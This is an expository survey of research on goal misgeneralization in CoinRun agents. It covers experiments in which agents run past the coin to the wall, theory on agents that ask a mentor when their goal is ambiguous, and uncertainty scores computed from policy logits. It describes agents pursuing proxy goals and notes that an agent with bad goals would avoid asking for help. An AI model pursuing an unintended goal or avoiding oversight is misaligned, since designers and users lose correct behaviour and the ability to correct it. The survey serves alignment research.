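# Reinforcement learning agents that ask a mentor for help when their training goal is ambiguous

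## CoinRun, proxy goals and the option of asking a mentor

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained machine learning system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. It can occur when two goals earn the same reward throughout training but require different actions afterwards. One proposed remedy is to let the system ask a mentor for help in situations where its training leaves the goal ambiguous. The mentor is a person or another program that can supply the right action. The first experiments on this remedy used a simple video game called CoinRun.

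In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment one time step at a time and receives a reward, a number that measures success. Training adjusts the agent to increase its return, the total reward over one attempt. This produces a policy, usually a neural network, that takes in the current observation and outputs a probability for each available action. In CoinRun, the observation is a color image of 64 by 64 pixels and there are 15 actions. The agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities. The policy might put nearly all the probability on one jump in one frame and spread it over several actions in the next, and researchers have tried to interpret that spread as a sign of uncertainty.

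The usual training algorithm for CoinRun is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It runs the current policy to collect gameplay data, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more probable. Because large changes can badly damage a policy, a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round. PPO learns only from actions and rewards, so it strengthens any behavior that led to reward, whichever goal that behavior serves.

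### The game and the test

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents learn a skill or memorize levels. A program generates each level from a random seed (procedural generation), so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on unseen ones. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the current version, in which the character must get past saws, pacing enemies and deadly chasms. A level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps; an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps.

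Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the coin's position in this game between training and testing. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, where the coin, worth a reward of 10, was always at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. Such a difference between training and deployment is called a distribution shift. An agent trained this way collects the coin on roughly 95% of levels by the end of training, but on the shifted levels the agents generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

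An agent can score low on the shifted levels because it learned the wrong goal or because it plays badly. In slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate bad play with an agent whose view they corrupted by changing the image contrast. To distinguish the two causes in CoinRun, they counted two outcomes. They recorded a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and they measured how often this happened on the training environments. They recorded goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but still reached the end of a shifted level, which takes skill because the agent has to clear every gap and dodge every enemy on the way.

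Their formal definition expresses the same distinction in terms of probability. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability that the agent follows path $\tau$ in the new environment if its policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible reward functions. Let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that path if the policy is a device, a rule that maps observations to actions without a goal, averaged over the possible rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal when its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on constructed paths in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path heading for the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The averages become intractable in large environments, so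 the CoinRun result relies on a simpler count of outcomes.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, it fails for lack of skill. They use "goal" to describe behavior, without assuming that the network represents a goal internally.

The raw success rate is a misleading measure of whether the agent pursues the coin, because an agent on its way to the wall will often run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 shifted levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that cycles blindly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their levels,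 the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so the effect is not specific to PPO. However, the agents that Langosco's group trained missed the coin less often than the group estimated a policy that cannot see it would. Any influence the coin has is still weak, and a return of 5 or 6 out of 10 on shifted levels is not evidence that an agent has partly learned the intended goal.

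Two further tests narrow down what the agent learned instead. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. "Move right" therefore describes its behavior better than "go to the wall", although the two coincide in ordinary levels. The other test examined the critic, a second output of the network that estimates the reward still to come and is used to guide training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate rose sharply near the end of the level, with no discernible difference between images with and without a visible coin. This suggests that the coin has little effect on at least some of what the network computes, which matters for any scheme that relies on the agent noticing a misplaced coin.

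### Why the training data cannot settle the goal

"Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level. The first was the intended goal, and the second was a proxy goal, a different goal that fitted the training record equally well. The agent's training therefore gave it no evidence that the proxy was wrong, and more levels of the same kind would not have changed that.

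Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, so training on such a level never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than an amount $C$ of the intended return. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing. Suppose also that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training can end with any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and falls short of the best intended return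 by more than $\beta C$.

A policy that pursues the proxy on every level loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within tolerance. In standard CoinRun, $\alpha$ is zero, so the condition holds even for an agent with a perfect training score.

The theorem shows that such a policy can pass training, but not whether training will find it. Similarly, a more general lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere, but not whether it will. Which goal an agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favor proxies that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback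 than the intended goal.

Humans can't always tell which goal is the proxy either. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than color, and the designer had never told the agent which one mattered.

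In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley gives a household example of this problem. A robot learns to make coffee on a surface that holds only mugs and ingredients during training. In deployment, a vase is in the way. Breaking it could be bad, harmless or even desirable, and the robot's experience is compatible with all three. A cleverer robot with the same experience couldn't tell which was true either, unless it got information from somewhere else. The vase is a new object, whereas the shifted CoinRun level contains a familiar coin and wall in an unfamiliar arrangement, and this difference is relevant to detecting the shift.

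### The case for letting the agent ask

If the training data doesn't show which goal is intended, someone has to supply that information. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a person can settle the CoinRun ambiguity with one bit of information, by choosing between two pictures that each show success under one of the candidate goals. Their agent first had to explore 50 of the shifted levels and work out what the two candidates were. Shah's group had already sketched a more general version of the idea in 2022, in which an agent keeps all the functions that fit the training data and defers to humans wherever those functions disagree. They warned that an agent that acts only when all the functions agree may be far too cautious to be useful.

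*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) was, to the team's knowledge, the first paper to study asking for help as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. The agent computes some measure of uncertainty at each step and asks for help when the measure crosses a threshold. Plaut, a co-author, has since built a wider research program around this approach. The argument for asking for help rests largely on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

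Training on more varied situations is the most natural alternative, and it works in CoinRun, where randomly placing the coin in even a small share of levels greatly reduces the problem. But the designer has to know to vary the coin's position. Plaut doubts that anyone can cover every situation an agent will meet in a sufficiently general environment, and adds that because the world keeps changing, some of those situations may not have been possible during training. Trinh and colleagues list everyday sources of such change, including people who get in the way, materials that a robot's gripper cannot handle, and mechanical wear. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, but acknowledge that their method requires access to such levels. When none are available before deployment, they point to asking for help.

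Trained systems often extend their behavior sensibly to new cases. But when several extensions fit the data equally well, a system picks the right one only through luck or because its designer's built-in assumptions happened to match the case. Plaut uses the vase example to answer the hope that an agent will simply generalize correctly.

Constant supervision would supply the missing information, but having a human watch every action becomes impractical as the number of deployed systems grows, and people may be too slow to approve each action before it happens. A second AI system could supervise instead, but it can misgeneralize too. Plaut thinks these approaches have some value but that none of them solves the problem. Letting the agent request supervision is meant to keep an outside source of information while allowing one person to look after many agents. The human may still be slow to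 respond, so the agent also needs something safe to do while it waits, such as standing still.

Plaut addresses two of the weak points in this case. The first is that at some ratio of agents to mentors, even occasional requests will swamp the mentors. Plaut replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work that they cannot at least partly supervise, but grants that commercial pressure may lead developers to do so anyway. The second is that an agent with bad goals would have reason not to ask. Plaut agrees, and presents the method as part of training an agent well, without claiming that it can catch a hostile one. The idea is to build an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and therefore has a reason to ask.

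An ordinary CoinRun agent is not built that way, which seems to me the harder problem. The ambiguity is in how the training levels relate to what the designer intended. The agent has a single policy, which can assign a high probability to its next jump even when that jump takes the agent over the coin. Only experiments can show whether any number computed from such an agent, or from the images it receives, goes up when the coin is not where it was during training.

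Asking for help also takes the mentor's time and effort. Trinh and colleagues judged that this burden varies too much between applications to quantify, so they left it out of the agent's reward and measured performance against how often the agent asks. An agent that asks at every step would collect the coin as reliably as its mentor does, but only because the mentor is playing the game. An evaluation therefore has to check whether the agent asks while it can still turn toward the coin or only once it is standing at the wall, and how much help it needs before it does what its designer intended.

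## Theory: how many questions an ideal learner would need

An ideal learner would keep track of every goal consistent with its training and ask the mentor only when those goals called for different actions. Learning theorists have worked out how many questions such a learner needs. It needs one for the CoinRun coin, but it can need vastly more when more goals are possible.

### Keeping every hypothesis that still fits

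*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, in which the learner may decline to answer but must not answer incorrectly. The learner starts with a hypothesis class $H$, a set of functions from inputs to outputs. One of these functions, the target, produces all the correct outputs, but the learner does not know which one it is. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or replies "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output. If any prediction is off by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the whole run fails, and the probability of failure must not exceed $\delta$. The learner must also keep its total number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed bound.

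For an agent with a mentor, the input is the current situation, the output is the right action, and "I don't know" is a request for help. The guarantee has to hold for any sequence of inputs, even one picked by an opponent. This suits an agent because its actions affect which situations it meets next. Other standard models of learning fit the problem less well. One assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which excludes distribution shift. Another lets the learner make mistakes and only limits their number.

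The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with everything the learner has seen so far. When $H$ is finite and the answers contain no noise, a simple procedure called the enumeration algorithm meets the KWIK conditions:

1. Begin with a version space that contains all of $H$.
2. When an input arrives, compute the output that each surviving hypothesis gives for it.
3. If all the outputs are the same, predict that output.
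4. If at least two outputs differ, ask for the correct one.
5. After an answer, discard every hypothesis that gave a different output.

The target never gives a wrong output, so it is never eliminated, and any unanimous prediction must be correct. When the remaining hypotheses disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the answer eliminates it. The learner starts with $|H|$ hypotheses, loses at least one per question and always keeps the target, so it asks at most $|H|-1$ questions in total.

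Li and colleagues illustrate the saving with a bar that has $n$ regular patrons. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. An owner who memorized the outcome for each group might have to ask about all $2^n$ groups, more than a million for 20 patrons. But there are only $n(n-1)$ ways to assign the two roles, or 380 for 20 patrons, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 379 questions. It needs fewer because an answer about one group also carries information about the others.

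### Two goals, one question

Suppose that, after training on standard CoinRun levels, an agent has narrowed the intended goal to two candidates, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", and knows which action a skilled player with each goal would take in any situation. The version space then contains two hypotheses, so the bound is $2-1 = 1$ question.

On a level like those in training, the coin is at the far end and the same action is best under both hypotheses at every step, so the agent never asks for help. Suppose the next level has the coin on the ground halfway along the path. This is a distribution shift, but walking on is still best under both hypotheses, so the agent walks into the coin and the level ends without it asking for help.

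On a third level, the coin lies on a platform above the path. When the character comes within reach of the platform, it should jump if the goal is "get the coin" and walk on if the goal is "reach the right-hand end", so the agent asks the mentor. If the mentor jumps, the agent discards "reach the right-hand end" and goes for the coin on this level and every later one; if the mentor walks on, it discards "get the coin". Either answer leaves a single hypothesis, so the agent never has to ask again.

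The agent also asks early enough for the answer to be useful, because the hypotheses first disagree where a coin-seeking player would leave the path, before the agent has passed the coin. It does not ask about changes that make no difference to what it should do. A detector of unfamiliar images would treat the coin at ground level the same as the coin on the platform, and would ask the mentor about both.

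One question is enough only if the agent remembers the answer. An agent that returned to its original two hypotheses after each level would ask again on every level where they conflict. Plaut notes that the agent in his group's CoinRun experiments does not learn from one level to the next, so the lifetime bound does not apply to them.

The intended goal also has to be one of the candidates. If the designer wanted the agent to collect coins and leave the enemies unharmed, the mentor's jump would still eliminate "reach the right-hand end". The agent would then stop asking, because it would have only one hypothesis left, even though that hypothesis is wrong. A learner with more hypotheses might eventually find that none of them fits the answers.

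Noise causes a different problem, because one wrong button press by the mentor could make the agent rule out the intended goal for good. The agent has to average over many answers to learn from unreliable ones. In the simplest such case, Li and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the bias of a coin from individual tosses. It needs $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ tosses to get within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, it needs 185 tosses.

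### When many features might matter

A realistic goal can depend on many details. Suppose outcomes differ in $n$ yes-or-no features, and an outcome counts as a success only if all the features that matter are present. Each feature might or might not matter, so there are $2^n$ hypotheses and the bound is $2^n-1$ questions. That is 7 for three features, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

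An unlucky order of cases can force the learner to ask all of these questions. Suppose all $n$ features matter. The learner first sees an outcome with none of them present. This outcome would be a success only if no features mattered, so the mentor's "no" eliminates just that hypothesis. Next come the outcomes with exactly one feature, where each "no" eliminates only the hypothesis that only that feature matters. Outcomes with two features follow, then three, and so on, with each question eliminating one hypothesis until only the correct one is left.

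Li and colleagues use rules of this kind, called conjunctions, to show how many questions it can take to avoid every mistake. By their count, a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows at least as fast as $2^{n/2}$, whereas a learner allowed to guess makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. The guesser says "no" whenever it is unsure. It is wrong only when the true answer is "yes", and a "yes" reveals that none of the absent features matters, which eliminates many hypotheses at once. For twenty features, 21 mistakes sounds much better than a million questions, unless each mistake does real damage, such as breaking a vase.

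An agent may need fewer questions than the worst case. If every answer eliminated half of the remaining hypotheses, $n$ questions would be enough. A KWIK learner cannot choose which situations it encounters, but an agent that could choose its own test cases would also need only $n$ questions. It could take an outcome with all the features, remove one feature at a time, and ask whether the result still counts as a success. Armstrong's group gave their CoinRun agent some of this freedom by having it show a person two contrasting pictures.

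### A mentor who does not always do the same thing

Enumeration also fails when the mentor's choices vary. A person who jumps nine times out of ten in some situation will eventually contradict every hypothesis that allows only one action there. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, handle this by replacing the list of remaining hypotheses with a set of weighted models, each of which gives a probability for every action the mentor might take. Their learner, the imitator, updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each answer, so models that gave the mentor's actual choice a high probability gain weight. It considers only the top models, which are those whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of the model itself and all the models ranked above it.

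The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

In the platform example, suppose the "coin" model gives jumping a probability of 0.9 and walking 0.1, while the "right-hand end" model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The minimums, 0.05 for jumping and 0.1 for walking, add up to 0.15, so the imitator asks with probability 0.85. If there is only one top model, its probabilities add up to 1 and the imitator never asks, even if that model gives jumping and walking equal probabilities. Only disagreement between models triggers a question, because a single model's equal probabilities may accurately describe a mentor whose choices vary.

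Cohen and colleagues prove that questions become rare. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions, and $w$ the weight that the true model of the mentor had at the start. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum can be finite only if the imitator asks less and less often, but the total number of questions may still be infinite. This would happen, for example, if the probability of asking fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The bound is very loose. With 15 actions, $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it is 900 million.

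A toy simulation gave a much better result than expected from the formula. The imitator stood in for a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly departed from their tastes. It began with about half a million models of the agent's choices. About three eighths of the 32,768 time steps brought a client request, and the imitator asked an average of 487 questions, or roughly one for every 25 requests. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

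Cohen and colleagues also show that an event that would be very unlikely with the mentor in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This result doesn't require anyone to specify the bad events in advance or reset the environment after a failure. However, the bound on an event's probability shrinks much more slowly than the event's probability under the mentor. The proof also requires the true model of the mentor to be among the imitator's models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic for a human. Finally, the probability that the true model ever drops out of the top group is at most $\alpha/w$, so $\alpha$ needs to be far smaller than the weight $w$, which nobody knows.

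### Errors that the agent cannot undo

Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees work by trying out actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show where this fails. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. It has no evidence about which is which, and it can't switch after trying one. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without a further assumption. Researchers usually assume that the agent can recover from any error or that someone will reset it, but neither assumption holds for a car that has crashed.

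A mentor who knows the way to Heaven solves the problem with one answer, but the agent has to recognize when it faces such a choice. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses worst-case reasoning for this. Its agent assigns probabilities to models of the world and takes the most probable ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of its total belief, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero, or if a randomly drawn guess about the world and the mentor suggests that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin.

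Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The proof uses a model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. No observation can count against this model until the event happens, so an agent with $\beta$ close enough to 1 keeps taking the model into account and either avoids the event or defers to the mentor.

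This agent requires too much computation to run, except with very simple sets of models. It also observes its reward at every step, which removes much of the difficulty of an ambiguous goal. For example, a CoinRun agent that saw its reward during deployment would learn that reaching the wall earns nothing.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop both the world models and the observed rewards. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x$ and either acts or asks the mentor, whose answer is the action $\pi^m(x)$. The function $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$. The product of these chances over all the steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the agent's. A small regret therefore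 means that the agent is about as safe as its mentor, so it may still be unsafe if the mentor is reckless.

To know when to ask, the agent needs some way to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The left-hand side is the difference in safety between the mentor's action for the current input $x$ and its action for another input $x'$. The assumption is that this difference is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. If $L = 2$ and the inputs are 0.01 apart, reusing the old answer lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

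Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that local generalization is not enough on its own. If the mentor could be following any policy that satisfies it, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof splits the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million random inputs and $L = 1$, and the agent has asked in only a few of the sections. It guesses wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about 4 in a million, while the mentor is certain to avoid one.

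The positive result therefore limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must have a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure, for inputs that an opponent chooses one at a time. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be random enough not to concentrate in a tiny region. These are the standard conditions for learning when mistakes are recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that with a mentor and local generalization, they are also enough when mistakes are fatal. If inputs have $n$ dimensions, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$,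 so both the total regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero as $T$ grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It defines regret by comparing two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. Some earlier work compared the mentor and agent only on the states that the agent reached. By that standard, an agent that has fallen into Hell incurs no regret there, because nothing it could do would help. Comparing separate runs is stricter and gives the same agent a regret of $T-1$.

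The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and at every step it draws a proposed action according to these weights. It then finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor chose that action, counting only states where it asked because they were unfamiliar. If that state is more than $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random on a small share of steps and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. This reweighting is a softer form of the elimination in KWIK learning.

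Regret stays low because the random checks limit how many errors the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how much regret each error can add. With a one-dimensional state, a million steps and $L = 1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 errors that each add at most 0.001, for a total regret of about 0.03. Questions become rare because each answer about an unfamiliar state makes the area around it familiar, and a limited space has a limited number of such areas. In this example, the agent asks about 1,000 questions because of unfamiliar states and about 32,000 as random checks.

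An early error in an environment with lasting consequences can spoil every later step, so the bound on lost reward is larger than the bound on catastrophe by a factor of about $T$. Plaut and colleagues arrive at a regret and a number of questions that both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Divided by $T$, both go to zero, and the team believes this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible errors, unlimited states and no resets. But the rate depends heavily on $n$. For a million steps, again without constants, the share of steps with a question comes out as follows:

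| Dimensions of the state ($n$) | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 12,288 (a CoinRun image) | 99.94% |

The last row treats each of the three color values of every pixel as a dimension. At that size, the formula gives a rate of one question every two steps only once the horizon reaches a number with about 7,400 digits. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is barely below constant asking when $n$ is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent examples before it starts would help considerably, because it would no longer have to learn about the whole space by asking questions.

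A mentor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can follow its trained policy or abstain for a reward of zero, and that tries the policy only in states close enough to its training. The paper proves that the agent's average regret against the best possible choices goes to zero if the states are independent draws from one distribution and the policy's reward changes only gradually with distance from training.

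### What a CoinRun agent lacks

PPO training produces one policy, so in KWIK learning terms the agent has a hypothesis class of size one, and the enumeration algorithm would ask $1-1 = 0$ questions. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would not ask either, because with only one model there is no disagreement to trigger a question. The guarantee that an agent with no questions makes no errors fails here because the agent's one policy is not the intended one.

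Li and colleagues give a small example of such a learner. A traveler has to find the cheapest of three routes and knows that the cost of each stretch depends on three features, but not how much each feature adds. After one trip along the middle route, which costs 13, the simplest estimate that fits the data puts the top route at 14. The traveler keeps taking the middle route and never finds out that the top one costs only 12. A learner that checked which costs the data determined would notice that the top route includes a type of stretch that is not a combination of those seen so far. Like the first traveler's estimate, a PPO agent's policy fits its training levels but includes no record that other answers would also have fit.

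An agent could hold several policies at once. Researchers use ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, as a rough substitute for a version space. An ensemble helps only if at least one of its policies goes for the coin. If all the networks have learned to run right, they will choose the same action in front of the platform.

Plaut's theorems do not require the agent to compare goals in this way, but they do require it to measure exactly how far the current state is from earlier ones, and that distance depends on how the agent represents states. If a coin covered 25 of the 4,096 pixels in a CoinRun image, moving it would change at most 50 pixels, or about 1%. An ordinary new level with different terrain would differ in far more pixels. The level with the misplaced coin is therefore closer in pixel distance to the training data than many levels on which the agent's policy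 is correct. Local generalization can hold in such a space only if $L$ is very large, because a tiny distance separates a state where walking on is right from one where it loses the coin. With a large $L$, the theorems guarantee little until the horizon is very long.

Plaut and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a medical example. If cancer risk rises abruptly when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are close in size but should not count as similar. They reply that the theorem only needs some suitable representation to exist, and that the agent doesn't need to know it as long as it can tell how far away the nearest familiar state is. For CoinRun, a suitable representation might record where the coin is relative to the character and the wall. But building that in takes the same foresight as varying the coin's position in training.

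The theorems also differ from PPO training in what counts as familiar. In the theorems, an agent trusts its proposed action because the mentor chose the same action in a similar state. A PPO agent's training frames come with rewards that fit both goals, but no mentor's choices. Even with a perfect measure of distance to those frames, the agent could not tell whether walking right had been correct there because it led to the wall or because it led to the coin.

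CoinRun is easier in one respect than the settings the theorems cover. Missing a coin affects only one level, because the next starts afresh, so an agent can occasionally ask for help too late without lasting harm. But it still needs a usable measure of distance. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard methods for detecting unusual inputs amount to measuring distance in a suitable space, and most of the methods his group tried on CoinRun did poorly.

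## How uncertainty is scored and how requests are counted

A PPO agent keeps no list of candidate goals, so researchers compute a score, called an uncertainty signal, from the numbers its network already produces or from the image. The agent compares this score with a threshold at each step.

### Scores from the action probabilities

The last layer of the policy network outputs one unbounded number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

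$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Suppose four actions have logits 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so the probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Trinh and colleagues tested five signals computed from logits or probabilities: the maximum probability, the maximum logit, the probability and logit of the action the agent drew, and the entropy. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues also tested the margin and the energy in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025). In the table, $\tilde a$ is the drawn action, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities.

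| Signal | Formula | Value in the example | The agent asks when it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | $\max_a p_a$ | 0.61 | low |
| Maximum logit | $\max_a z_a$ | 2 | low |
| Sampled probability | $p_{\tilde a}$ | 0.61, 0.22 or 0.08 | low |
| Sampled logit | $z_{\tilde a}$ | 2, 1 or 0 | low |
| Margin | $p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$ | 0.39 | low |
| Entropy | $-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$ | 1.05 nats | high |
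| Energy | $-\ln\sum_a e^{z_a}$ | −2.49 | high |

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across actions. It is zero when one action has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ actions are equally likely. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

The maximum probability, the margin and the entropy are often correlated, but they can rank the same two frames differently. For example, a policy with 15 actions might split its probability evenly between two of them in one frame, and in another give one action 0.5 and split the other half evenly among the remaining 14. The maximum probability is 0.5 in both frames. The margin is 0 in the first and 0.46 in the second, so an agent that uses the margin asks sooner in the first. The entropy is 0.69 nats in the first and 2.01 in the second, so an agent that uses entropy asks sooner in the second.

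The sampled probability depends on which action the agent happens to draw. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent in the four-action example would ask for help on 39% of its visits to the same frame. This makes some sense, because the agent asks only when it is about to do something it rarely does, and the mentor's action replaces the rare one. But an agent that has learned to run right will usually run past a coin, so it is unlikely to ask for help when it does.

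All these scores treat the 15 actions as different choices, but in CoinRun some of them have the same effect. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) lists seven actions for the original game: left, right, jump, down, jump-left, jump-right and do nothing. The current version has 15 because Cobbe and colleagues gave all 16 games in their collection the same set of actions, some of which do nothing in some games. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, grouped the actions by their visible effects over the next five steps and found nine groups in CoinRun. If three actions have the same effect and the network splits its probability evenly among them, the scores indicate uncertainty (the maximum probability is 0.33, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 1.10 nats) even though every action the agent might take has the same effect.

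The average entropy of Keshari's CoinRun agents was 2.26 nats, out of a possible 2.71. Adding up the probabilities of actions that were equivalent in the current state reduced it to 0.93, so 59% of the original entropy came from actions that did the same thing. PPO encourages this because the training objective usually includes a small bonus for entropy, and spreading probability over equivalent actions increases the bonus without reducing the reward. Keshari trained these agents for only 8 million steps, compared with the 200 million that Langosco and colleagues used. A fully trained policy probably has less entropy overall, but it has the same redundant actions.

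Not all of the remaining spread reflects ignorance. When Keshari made the same agents always take their most probable action, their average return on new levels fell from 5.72 to 3.57, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3.28 earned by choosing actions at random. One plausible reason is that an agent without randomness can repeat a failing move forever.

### Scores from the logits

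Adding 3 to every logit in the example gives 5, 4, 3 and 3. Each exponential grows by the same factor, $e^3$, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities don't change, and neither do the margin and the entropy. The maximum logit rises from 2 to 5, and the log-sum-exp, which is the energy without its minus sign, rises from 2.49 to 5.49. In general,

$$\ln\sum_b e^{z_b+c} = c+\ln\sum_b e^{z_b}.$$

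The maximum logit and the energy can therefore react to a change in the overall level of the logits that leaves every probability as it was. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this level is informative. They start from the identity

$$\ln \max_a p_a = \max_a z_a - \ln\sum_b e^{z_b},$$

which in the example is $-0.49 = 2 - 2.49$. In an image classifier, both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar images. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

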